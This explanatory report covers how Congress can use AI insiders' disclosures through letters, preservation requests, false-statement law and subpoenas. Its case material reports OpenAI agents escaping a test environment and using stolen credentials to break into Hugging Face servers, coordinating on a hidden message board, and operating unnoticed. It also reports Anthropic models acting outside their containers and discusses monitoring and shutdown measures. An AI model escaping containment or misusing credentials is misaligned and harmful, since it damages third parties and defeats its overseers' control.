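# What Congress can do with an AI insider's disclosure: hearings, inquiries, referrals and legislation

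## What a disclosure gives Congress and what powers follow

The United States Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes federal law, decides how the government spends money, and investigates subjects on which it might legislate. Some of what its members know about artificial intelligence companies comes from insiders, the current and former employees and contractors of those companies. A disclosure is information about a company's conduct that an insider gives to a member of Congress, a committee or their staff, or makes public so that Congress learns of it.

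A disclosure does not legally oblige anyone in Congress to act or the company to respond. It is useful because members learn where to look, for example which executive received a warning, on what date, and in which email. They can then write to the company, subpoena it for documents or testimony, hold hearings, ask the auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a review, refer the matter to a prosecutor or regulator, or write a new law. Which of these makes sense depends on who in Congress takes up the matter and what the insider has shown.

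In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress routinely checks on government agencies, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on people outside Congress to report trouble. The second kind fits insiders well. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives an example from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care in the government's health system. Both parties investigated, and Congress passed legislation.

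The handbook describes its lessons as also "generally applicable" to private companies, but applying them to AI companies requires some care. Congress created the Department of Veterans Affairs, funds it every year and can rewrite its duties. An AI company raises its own money and owes Congress only what existing law requires.

### Committees and the people who run them

Each chamber's rules assign each of its committees a set of subjects, called its jurisdiction. A committee has only the powers that its chamber has delegated to it. Its investigations must fall within its jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains. The second requirement means that an investigation must concern something on which Congress could pass a law.

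No single congressional committee is responsible for artificial intelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, heads the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government keeps its in-house AI safety researchers, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). But the judiciary committees handle criminal law, and the homeland security committees take an interest in hacking, so an insider reporting a security failure could reasonably approach several committees.

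In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a panel set up for that one subject. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that some members privately disliked the idea because the new panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. One senior Democrat liked it because the new panel could learn about AI so that other committees' staff would not have to.

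A committee's chair comes from the chamber's majority party, and the ranking member is the senior member from the other party. Investigative power belongs to the whole chamber, which writes its rules by majority vote and delegates that power to committees, where the majority party normally holds most of the seats. Those rules let chairs call hearings and open inquiries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules give ranking members no authority to start an official hearing or investigation or to issue a subpoena.

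The minority keeps some smaller rights. It can call a limited number of its own witnesses at a hearing, and every member of a House committee gets up to five minutes with each witness. In most Senate committees the chair needs the ranking member's consent before issuing a subpoena, whereas almost all House committees let the chair act alone. Any member may ask a company or its employees to cooperate, but the company may decline, and a ranking member cannot compel it to comply.

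This makes the election of 3 November 2026 unusually important for AI insiders. Democrats have made most of the calls for new AI rules, but Republicans control both chambers, and therefore chair the committees, until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take over both chambers. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’* (Rosenberg, 2026). They had won at least 240 of the 435 House seats by 5 November, according to the tally of Associated Press race calls in *120th Congress* (America 2.0, 2026).

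Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and two days later he named a leadership team with Brian Schatz of Hawaii as majority whip (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Robert Garcia of California is likely to chair the House Oversight committee. Many of the members who could only ask AI companies for documents in 2026 will therefore serve on committees whose chairs can demand them.

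They may not do so, however. Democrats have signalled inquiries into the Justice Department's independence, the Department of Homeland Security and the business interests of President Trump's family, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). An AI disclosure will compete with those inquiries for staff and hearing time.

### Why Congress cannot punish a company

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the executive branch, led by the President, the power to enforce them. Courts decide the cases that result. So a committee that is convinced a company has broken the law cannot charge it, fine it or shut it down. Justice Department prosecutors bring criminal charges, and regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission pursue companies that deceive consumers. Congress could pass a law requiring a licence to build the most powerful AI models, but an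 executive agency would have to grant or refuse each licence.

Two Supreme Court decisions rule out the obvious ways around this. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) struck down a statute that let a single chamber cancel the Attorney General's decision to let someone stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) struck down part of a budget law that let the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, dictate spending cuts. The Court held that Congress may not control an officer who executes the law.

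Under *Chadha*, a Senate committee's vote that a company must stop testing a model binds nobody. Under *Bowsher*, Congress cannot create an AI inspector who can order the tests to stop and whom only Congress can dismiss. *Bowsher* concerned the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, and the ruling is one reason the GAO audits and recommends but does not give orders to companies. The Constitution also forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, a law that declares a named person guilty.

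Congress can compel companies and witnesses to provide information, but it depends on the other branches to enforce this power when a company refuses. It must ordinarily seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the company has to comply. Companies and witnesses under subpoena also keep their constitutional rights, including a person's Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony.

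### Three disclosures from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and obtain information for a task. OpenAI published a technical account in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

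A more damaging story followed in late September, when The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI has since said it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

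The newspaper's reporters had seen messages in which the employees described their worries. They relied on the employees' word for the further claim that no extra security measures followed, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI's own testing records would presumably show whether that claim is true.

Jacob Coxon's disclosure was quite different. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September after four months, gave up a stake in the company and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including the researcher Evan Hubinger, who called Coxon "correct". These statements are good evidence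 of what some people inside Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The published warnings also didn't rely on any particular document or decision that an investigator could find.

Then OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail.

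The researchers give a different account in a public letter and in posts that ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) described. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

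### Matching the tool to the disclosure

An insider may have evidence that a company broke a law, said something false in public, or is doing something dangerous that no law forbids. A single disclosure can contain more than one of these, and it helps to separate them because a tool that suits one may be useless for another.

| What the insider shows | Tools that suit it | Who can impose a consequence |
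|---|---|---|
| A crime or regulatory breach | A request that the company preserve its records; a referral | Prosecutors, regulators and courts |
| A false public statement | A subpoena for internal records; questioning under oath | Investors, customers and the company's board; courts if the falsehood broke a law |
| A danger that no law forbids | A hearing; a GAO review of what federal agencies are doing; a bill | No public authority, until Congress changes the law |

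When a disclosure contains evidence of a crime, Congress can often be most useful by referring it to a prosecutor or regulator. A referral is a request to examine a possible violation, and the recipient may decline. The federal anti-hacking statute covers breaking into servers with stolen credentials, as happened at Hugging Face, but it generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. Since software carried out that break-in, prosecutors would have to show what the people at OpenAI knew or intended.

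The two employees' emails help only a little here. They suggest that executives had been told that monitoring was weak, which sounds more like carelessness than a plan to hack. The emails may matter more in a private lawsuit, which wouldn't require any action by a committee. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, expects the newspaper's story to become "Exhibit One" if people harmed by the agents sue.

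Committees are better suited to investigating false statements, because investigators can compare the company's public statements with its private records and question executives under oath. The dispute over the three dismissals may be such a case. OpenAI says that safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals, and the researchers say that they did. OpenAI holds the investigation file and the emails in which managers decided on the firings, which would help considerably to show who is right. A committee chair could subpoena these records, but a ranking member could only request them.

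Whether a company can be penalized for a falsehood depends largely on whom it misled. Misleading investors can breach securities law, misleading customers can breach consumer law, and knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime. Misleading the public about why the three researchers lost their jobs may break no law. The dismissals themselves could be unlawful if a statute protected what the researchers did, but federal whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to government bodies or supervisors, and METR is neither.

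Coxon's warning is the hardest for Congress to use. No federal statute forbids a company to race its competitors or to build a technology that its own staff fear, so a referral would give a prosecutor no offense to charge. In the same week, OpenAI itself was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, which suggests that federal law imposed few.

Congress may investigate even when the disclosed conduct is legal. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court said the power of inquiry covers "proposed or possibly needed statutes" as well as existing ones, so a committee can subpoena a company's safety records without suspecting a crime. But if the conduct is legal, those records cannot support a fine or an order to stop. The committee can publish what it learned and hope that customers, investors or the company's board react, or Congress can make the dangerous conduct illegal.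 A new criminal law could punish only later conduct, because the Constitution bars Congress from attaching criminal punishment to conduct that was lawful at the time.

The change of control in January will help Congress investigate more than it will help it legislate. Trump can still veto bills, and before the election he told an interviewer, "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he added that there would probably be deals at some point. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. A law that binds Anthropic or OpenAI will therefore almost certainly need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Democratic chairs in the House will be able to start an inquiry into either company without Republican votes. Those in the Senate will be able to start one too, and on most committees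 they can issue subpoenas with the ranking member's consent.

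## Letters and other voluntary requests

Members of Congress usually start with voluntary requests because they don't need anyone's permission to make them. An oversight letter is a written request for answers or documents, which the recipient has no legal duty to provide. Any member can send one, alone or with colleagues, and most contain numbered questions and a deadline.

Members can also request a briefing, in which company staff explain an event to members or their aides, usually in private. A company may be more willing to discuss an unpatched security hole in a private briefing than in a letter that a member will probably post online. But a briefing often leaves no transcript, so it is hard to prove later what the company claimed. In a voluntary interview, congressional staff question one person, such as an executive or the insider. That person can bring a lawyer, refuse particular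 questions or leave.

A preservation request asks a company to keep records that Congress may want later. In August 2021, for example, the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol asked 35 telecommunications and social media companies to keep records that might be relevant to its inquiry. The request itself is not binding, but 18 U.S.C. 1512(c) makes it a federal crime to corruptly destroy records to keep them out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress. A company that deletes files after receiving such a request will have difficulty arguing that the deletion was routine.

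The timing of a preservation request matters because it cannot recover messages that have already been automatically deleted. OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with an outside researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

A chair's letter carries more weight than other members' letters because a subpoena may follow it. Even so, companies sometimes go months without fully answering one. In March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026), who chair the Senate Judiciary Committee and two of its subcommittees, complained that Meta had not fully answered five letters sent between April and September 2025. In July Grassley (2026) was still seeking a full answer to the first letter, 15 months after sending it.

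### Turning a disclosure into questions

An insider's evidence lets congressional staff ask a question they already know the answer to. In a July 2024 letter, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI whether its employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity practices (Schatz, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already said publicly that he sent the board a memo about weak security, so a "no" from the company would have been easy to disprove.

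Congressional staff can also ask a company for a figure. Whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally restricted what employees could report. Grassley (2024) then asked how many requests OpenAI had received from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. The count would help show whether employees had been seeking permission, and Grassley could request it without identifying anyone who had signed an agreement.

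Citing published reporting in a letter can help protect a source's identity. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator then asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. An aide with a private source could similarly cite an article and ask for more than the source knows. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendations from its own Safety and Security Committee, and an insider could help check the answer.

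Members of Congress can also use a letter to compare a company's public claims with what insiders have described. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI in August 2024 because of "the discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

Asking for particular documents is riskier. The three Senate chairs attached to their March letter a list of file names obtained from Meta whistleblowers. They asked for any record whose name matched one on the list or had previously matched one, so that the request would still cover a file that had been renamed. Such a precise request makes it hard for a company to say it cannot find the record, but the company may also learn from it whose access logs to examine.

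Two Meta researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, say they lost their jobs because of this kind of exposure. Both had helped the Judiciary Committee anonymously. In a letter that Grassley released, their lawyers allege that Meta identified them partly from the titles of documents they had given the committee, and that Meta records which employees open which files. The lawyers also point to the declarations, which the committee published with details of the researchers' roles, and to a Washington Post article that quoted a message sent to DeFriez personally.

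The chairs' list cannot explain DeFriez's dismissal, because Meta gave him notice on 13 January, two months before the March letter. Meta dismissed Sevedge on 20 May. DeFriez's managers told him that a reorganization had eliminated his role, which the lawyers call an excuse. Still, the case should worry anyone drafting questions for an AI company, where only a handful of people may have opened a particular safety evaluation. A request for all evaluations of pre-release models over several months covers the same document without naming it. This makes it easier for the company to leave the document out, but that risk seems worth taking while the source still works there. Before sending a request, staff should ask the insider how many colleagues had access.

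### OpenAI's answers in 2024

The five senators asked OpenAI 12 questions after reports that it had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model and bound departing employees to restrictive agreements. OpenAI replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. It said it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald.

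The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. On 1 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would allocate at least 20 percent to safety efforts across the whole company. His wording was broader than the company's 2023 pledge, which committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to one research effort, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. "Safety efforts" could also include routine work, such as filtering harmful requests.

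Grassley sent his letter on the same day as Altman's post. The senator's staff had already spoken to OpenAI twice in July and requested records. OpenAI responded through the press that it had voided its non-disparagement provisions, which barred people from criticizing the company, and had updated its documents. But Grassley's spokesperson said the company had not yet provided the agreements his staff had requested, which the senator needed to check OpenAI's claim.

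### The letters about Hugging Face

The first of the 2026 requests covered here was also the only bipartisan one. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. They wanted it as soon as possible but set no date and included no numbered questions, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*.

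Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House Democrats made a more demanding request on 10 August (Casar, 2026). They sent OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish the logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to a conference presentation, its own published report, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

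These publications answered some of the questions. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had first broken through OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company let the evaluations continue. OpenAI also described its work on shutting down misbehaving systems automatically, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, alerts go to staff, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

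OpenAI did not hand over the logs. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) listed nine matters that the company had left unanswered. For example, OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but had not described or counted them. It had not said how it classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities. It also had not said whether it had shared information with law enforcement, or what happened to the credentials and data that the models took.

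One of Casar's nine complaints is weaker than the rest, because he wanted a commitment to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, and no company could honestly give one. The missing counts are more serious, and Anthropic withheld them too. Casar (2026) noted in a follow-up to Anthropic that the company had replied on 24 August to a similar letter about its own security incidents. Anthropic did not say how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Without such figures, Congress cannot tell whether the Hugging Face attack was an isolated event or an unusually visible example of a common problem.

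Casar also objected to OpenAI's reliance on outside investigators. They had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of message boards in May. A week later Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages its agents had posted on public websites.

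Two more senators wrote to OpenAI on 10 September. One of them, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation and asked 16 questions. OpenAI referred reporters to its published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

In Casar's letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it considered this a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The researchers maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the researchers had written to OpenAI's own safety bodies that employees could no longer tell where the line was. The members wanted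 answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December.

| Sender and date | What they asked for | Deadline | OpenAI's known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz and four other senators, 22 July 2024 | Answers to 12 questions | 13 August 2024 | Replied on 31 July |
| Grassley, 1 August 2024 | Answers to three questions, with records | 15 August 2024 | Answered through the press; had not yet provided the agreements staff requested in July |
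| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July 2026 | A briefing | None | None reported |
| Casar and 28 other House Democrats, 10 August 2026 | Answers to 23 questions; the logs | 24 August | Replied on 31 August, largely citing published reports; withheld the logs |
| Casar, 2 September 2026 | Full answers, including on nine neglected points | 15 September | None reported |
| Blumenthal, 9 September 2026 | Answers to seven questions | 24 September | None reported |
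| Casar and other House Democrats (20 in all), 29 October 2026 | Answers to 11 sets of questions | 13 November | None reported |

### When a false answer is a crime

A company may refuse to answer a letter, but lying in reply can be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can face up to five years in prison, even if the statement was not made under oath. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to violating this statute by lying in a written statement to two congressional intelligence committees.

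A false reply to a letter from Congress is not always an offense under section 1001. Apart from certain administrative matters, the offense covers only an "investigation or review" that is conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or "office of the Congress" and complies with the rules of the House or Senate (section 1001(c)(2)). In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the false statement fell within such an investigation.

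Suppose OpenAI had told Blumenthal that it gave METR everything METR requested, knowing this was false. Blumenthal signed his letter as a United States senator, without a committee title, and did not say that any committee was investigating. A prosecutor would have to argue that one senator's office is an "office of the Congress" and that his questions amounted to a review consistent with Senate rules. The case would be hard to win because individual members cannot open an official investigation on their own authority.

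Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on 16 July 2026 about Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive at the company (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). She had testified to Hawley's subcommittee in April 2025 that Meta built censorship tools with the Chinese government and that its executives misled Congress. Meta had already obtained an arbitration order that broadly restrains her from criticizing the company, and it has continued to pursue her in arbitration since she testified.

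Hawley signed this letter as chair of the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. He wrote that the subcommittee "is investigating" whether Meta made false statements to Congress and whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry. One of his seven requests was for records of any effort to monitor Wynn-Williams's public statements or travel. If Meta knowingly and falsely replied that it had none, section 1001 would very probably apply. Meta's lawyers could still dispute whether the subject lay within the subcommittee's jurisdiction, but they would have a much weaker argument than OpenAI's lawyers in the Blumenthal example.

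By the same reasoning, the statute probably wouldn't cover lying to Casar's 29 signatories or to the five senators who wrote in 2024. Grassley's 2024 letter comes a little closer to being covered, because he signed as ranking member of the Budget Committee. But that post gave him no power to open an investigation either, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreements had no obvious connection to the federal budget. The statute more plausibly covers answers to the Ogles and Ramirez request, since a subcommittee's chair signed it and a briefing on a major hack could count as a "review".

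Leaving something out is usually safer for a company than lying about it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court held that concealing a fact violates section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. A voluntary request ordinarily does not create that duty. A misleading half-truth is riskier, but prosecutors must still prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it.

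A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1505, punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an inquiry by either chamber or one of its committees. Congress has defined "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, which can include making false statements or withholding, altering or destroying documents. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), an appeals court held that the statute can cover an inquiry before the committee formally authorizes it. A jury convicted the political consultant Roger Stone under section 1505 in 2019, partly for lying about the existence of records that the House Intelligence Committee had requested. Trump later pardoned him.

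Section 1505 could well apply if a company secretly edited its logs before sending them to a subcommittee. Openly declining a voluntary request is different. OpenAI publicly refused to give Casar the logs, and the letter requesting them did not come from a committee.

Hawley's suspicion about Meta falls between these cases. Companies may normally enforce their contracts, so prosecutors would need evidence that Meta used the arbitration to keep information from the subcommittee, rather than to stop Wynn-Williams promoting her book. Records of how Meta monitored her and what it told third parties about her testimony might provide that evidence. Section 1505 protects the inquiry more than the witness, so revenge alone would be harder to prosecute under it.

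### Whether letters are worth sending

These letters are easy to dismiss as publicity because members post them with press releases, several members ask overlapping questions, and much of what OpenAI gave Casar was already public. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024, described congressional oversight as "badly needed" but called the five senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the fear of speaking out, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Casar also wanted more than letters. He, Ramirez and colleagues wrote to the Speaker of the House asking for hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

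The best argument for written questions is that they commit a company to an answer that someone may later be able to check. In December 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Facebook (now Meta) whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression and anxiety, and the company wrote back "No."

Five years later, people suing Meta said in a court brief that, in an internal study from late 2019, users who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week had reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Grassley and colleagues cited the episode in their March 2026 letter and asked Meta whether the allegations were accurate. Meta might reply that a study of users in general did not establish a correlation for teenage girls. Even so, the earlier one-word answer gave the senators a definite claim to compare with the company's research.

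The comparison came too late to be much use to a prosecutor. The government generally has five years to charge someone with making a false statement, and the plaintiffs filed their brief in November 2025, only weeks before that period would have ended. A new false answer would start a new five-year period. This gives some force to Hawley's last request, that Meta explain in detail any of Wynn-Williams's factual assertions it disputes. Meta can either leave her testimony unchallenged or dispute it with new claims that carry their own legal risk.

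OpenAI's correspondence with Casar was less conclusive. In August Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident might happen. OpenAI's reply did not mention the two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring. The House Democrats pointed this out in October, after The New York Times had reported the warnings. Because OpenAI said nothing about warnings, Casar has an awkward omission rather than a false denial in writing, and OpenAI can say that it never denied receiving one.

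Investigators can at least see from the omission which question to ask again. After 3 January, a Democratic chair with jurisdiction could ask OpenAI that question as part of a committee investigation. A knowingly false answer would then risk prosecution, and if OpenAI again didn't answer, the chair could seek a subpoena.

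## Subpoenas and what happens when a company refuses

A subpoena is a legally binding order to produce documents or testify. As of early December 2026, no congressional subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic over their security incidents appeared to be public. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies, but the commission does not act for Congress.

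Some other AI developers have received congressional subpoenas on different subjects. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for records of their dealings with the government over content moderation. That July the committee scheduled a vote on holding Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress, the offense of defying a congressional subpoena. Jordan called off the vote after Meta turned over more internal documents. Such disputes often end in a deal, and how favorable it is to Congress depends on what Congress could do if the company kept refusing.

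### Who can issue a subpoena

Each committee sets its own subpoena rules. The current rules are those of the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027. Committees in the next Congress will adopt their own rules early that year, probably with few changes.

House rules let a committee delegate its subpoena power to its chair, and most committees have done so. The chair of House Oversight can issue a subpoena without telling the ranking member beforehand, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). At House Homeland Security, the chair must notify the ranking member and, where practicable, consult 24 hours ahead. Energy and Commerce asks for 72 hours. The ranking member cannot veto a subpoena on any of these committees. Armed Services requires a majority vote to issue one.

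Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. A determined chair can usually win the vote, but one or two reluctant colleagues may be enough to block the subpoena.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee dropped this requirement in 2025. Its chair can now issue a subpoena alone after giving the ranking member 72 hours' notice, not counting weekends, and can skip the wait by certifying in writing that the matter is urgent. The chair of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) has a similar power with 48 hours' notice. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025) found no other Senate panel whose chair could override a ranking member's objection without a vote.

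As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz wanted the same power. The committee postponed a vote on his proposal in January 2025 and was still using its old rules that June. Under those rules, a subpoena goes to a committee vote if the ranking member objects within 72 hours. The vote is valid only if at least one minority member attends, so the minority can block a subpoena by staying away.

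The minority can sometimes force a vote on a subpoena. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved in a House Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats, and the committee's Republican chair issued the subpoena on 5 August. Several Republican chairs could have subpoenaed AI executives, and on some committees a few Republican members could have done it by voting with the Democrats. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) was therefore a little too pessimistic when it suggested that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could get the executives under oath.

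A separate law, 5 U.S.C. 2954, lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request records from federal agencies. Democrats could have used it to request records of the Commerce Department's tests of OpenAI's models. The law does not cover OpenAI's records, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce a request when an agency refuses.

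A subpoena can also order someone to attend a deposition, in which members or staff question a witness under oath, usually in private. At its depositions, House Oversight lets a witness bring two personal lawyers but excludes lawyers who represent anyone else, so an OpenAI engineer could testify without the company's lawyer listening. On Senate Homeland Security, the chair can rule that a company lawyer has a conflict of interest and require the witness to find another lawyer.

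### What makes a subpoena valid

A company that thinks a subpoena is invalid usually cannot sue to stop it. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers issuing subpoenas. The company has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to try to enforce the subpoena, and then raise its objections in court.

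A judge will then ask whether the chamber authorized the committee to investigate the subject, whether the investigation has a valid legislative purpose, and whether the documents or questions are pertinent to it.

Courts sometimes overturn contempt convictions because the committee's inquiry was not properly authorized. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee with authority to investigate lobbying demanded the names of people who had bought political books in bulk. The Supreme Court read "lobbying activities" to mean direct approaches to Congress and ruled that the bookseller had been free to refuse. In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), the Court overturned a conviction because the committee had skipped a vote that its own rules required before a major investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee could safely demand logs showing how OpenAI's agents stole credentials.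 It would have more trouble demanding records of the copyrighted books OpenAI used for training, because copyright is a subject for the Judiciary Committee.

Courts are much more willing to accept that an investigation has a legislative purpose. *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate investigation of Attorney General Harry Daugherty, whose Justice Department had failed to prosecute people involved in a corruption scandal. The Senate subpoenaed Daugherty's brother, an Ohio banker, who refused to appear. A lower court sided with him because it thought the Senate was in effect putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed because the running of the Justice Department was a subject "on which legislation could be had", and it presumed that the Senate wanted the information for that reason.

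Later cases made the test even easier for Congress to meet. The Court warned in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure". But in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) it refused to examine the motives of a committee that was otherwise acting within its powers. In *Eastland*, the Court added that an investigation may run up "blind alleys" and need not have a predictable result. A committee therefore doesn't have to show that a bill is likely, or even that anyone has written one.

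An AI company would probably cite *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), in which the Supreme Court blocked a House investigation of a failed property venture and said that Congress had no general power to look into private affairs. The Court has since largely discredited that decision. In *de la Torre v. Cassidy* (July 2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a Senate investigation into the bankruptcy of Steward Health Care, a private hospital company. Judge Millett found that even a cursory look at the case showed that the subpoena was legitimate. If Congress can investigate why a hospital chain failed, it can surely investigate why a company's software broke into another company's servers during a test. It could pass a law requiring companies to isolate such tests or report escapes.

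A careless chair could still make the case harder by announcing that the aim was to prove OpenAI guilty of hacking. The company would then argue that the committee was doing a prosecutor's job. The argument would probably fail, as it did in *McGrain*, but it might add months to the dispute.

*Watkins* and *Barenblatt* differ on pertinence. John Watkins, a union organizer, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but would not identify people he believed had left the Communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins could not tell whether the questions were relevant. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college teacher, refused to tell the same committee whether he had been a Communist. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, partly because he knew the subject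 was Communist influence in education.

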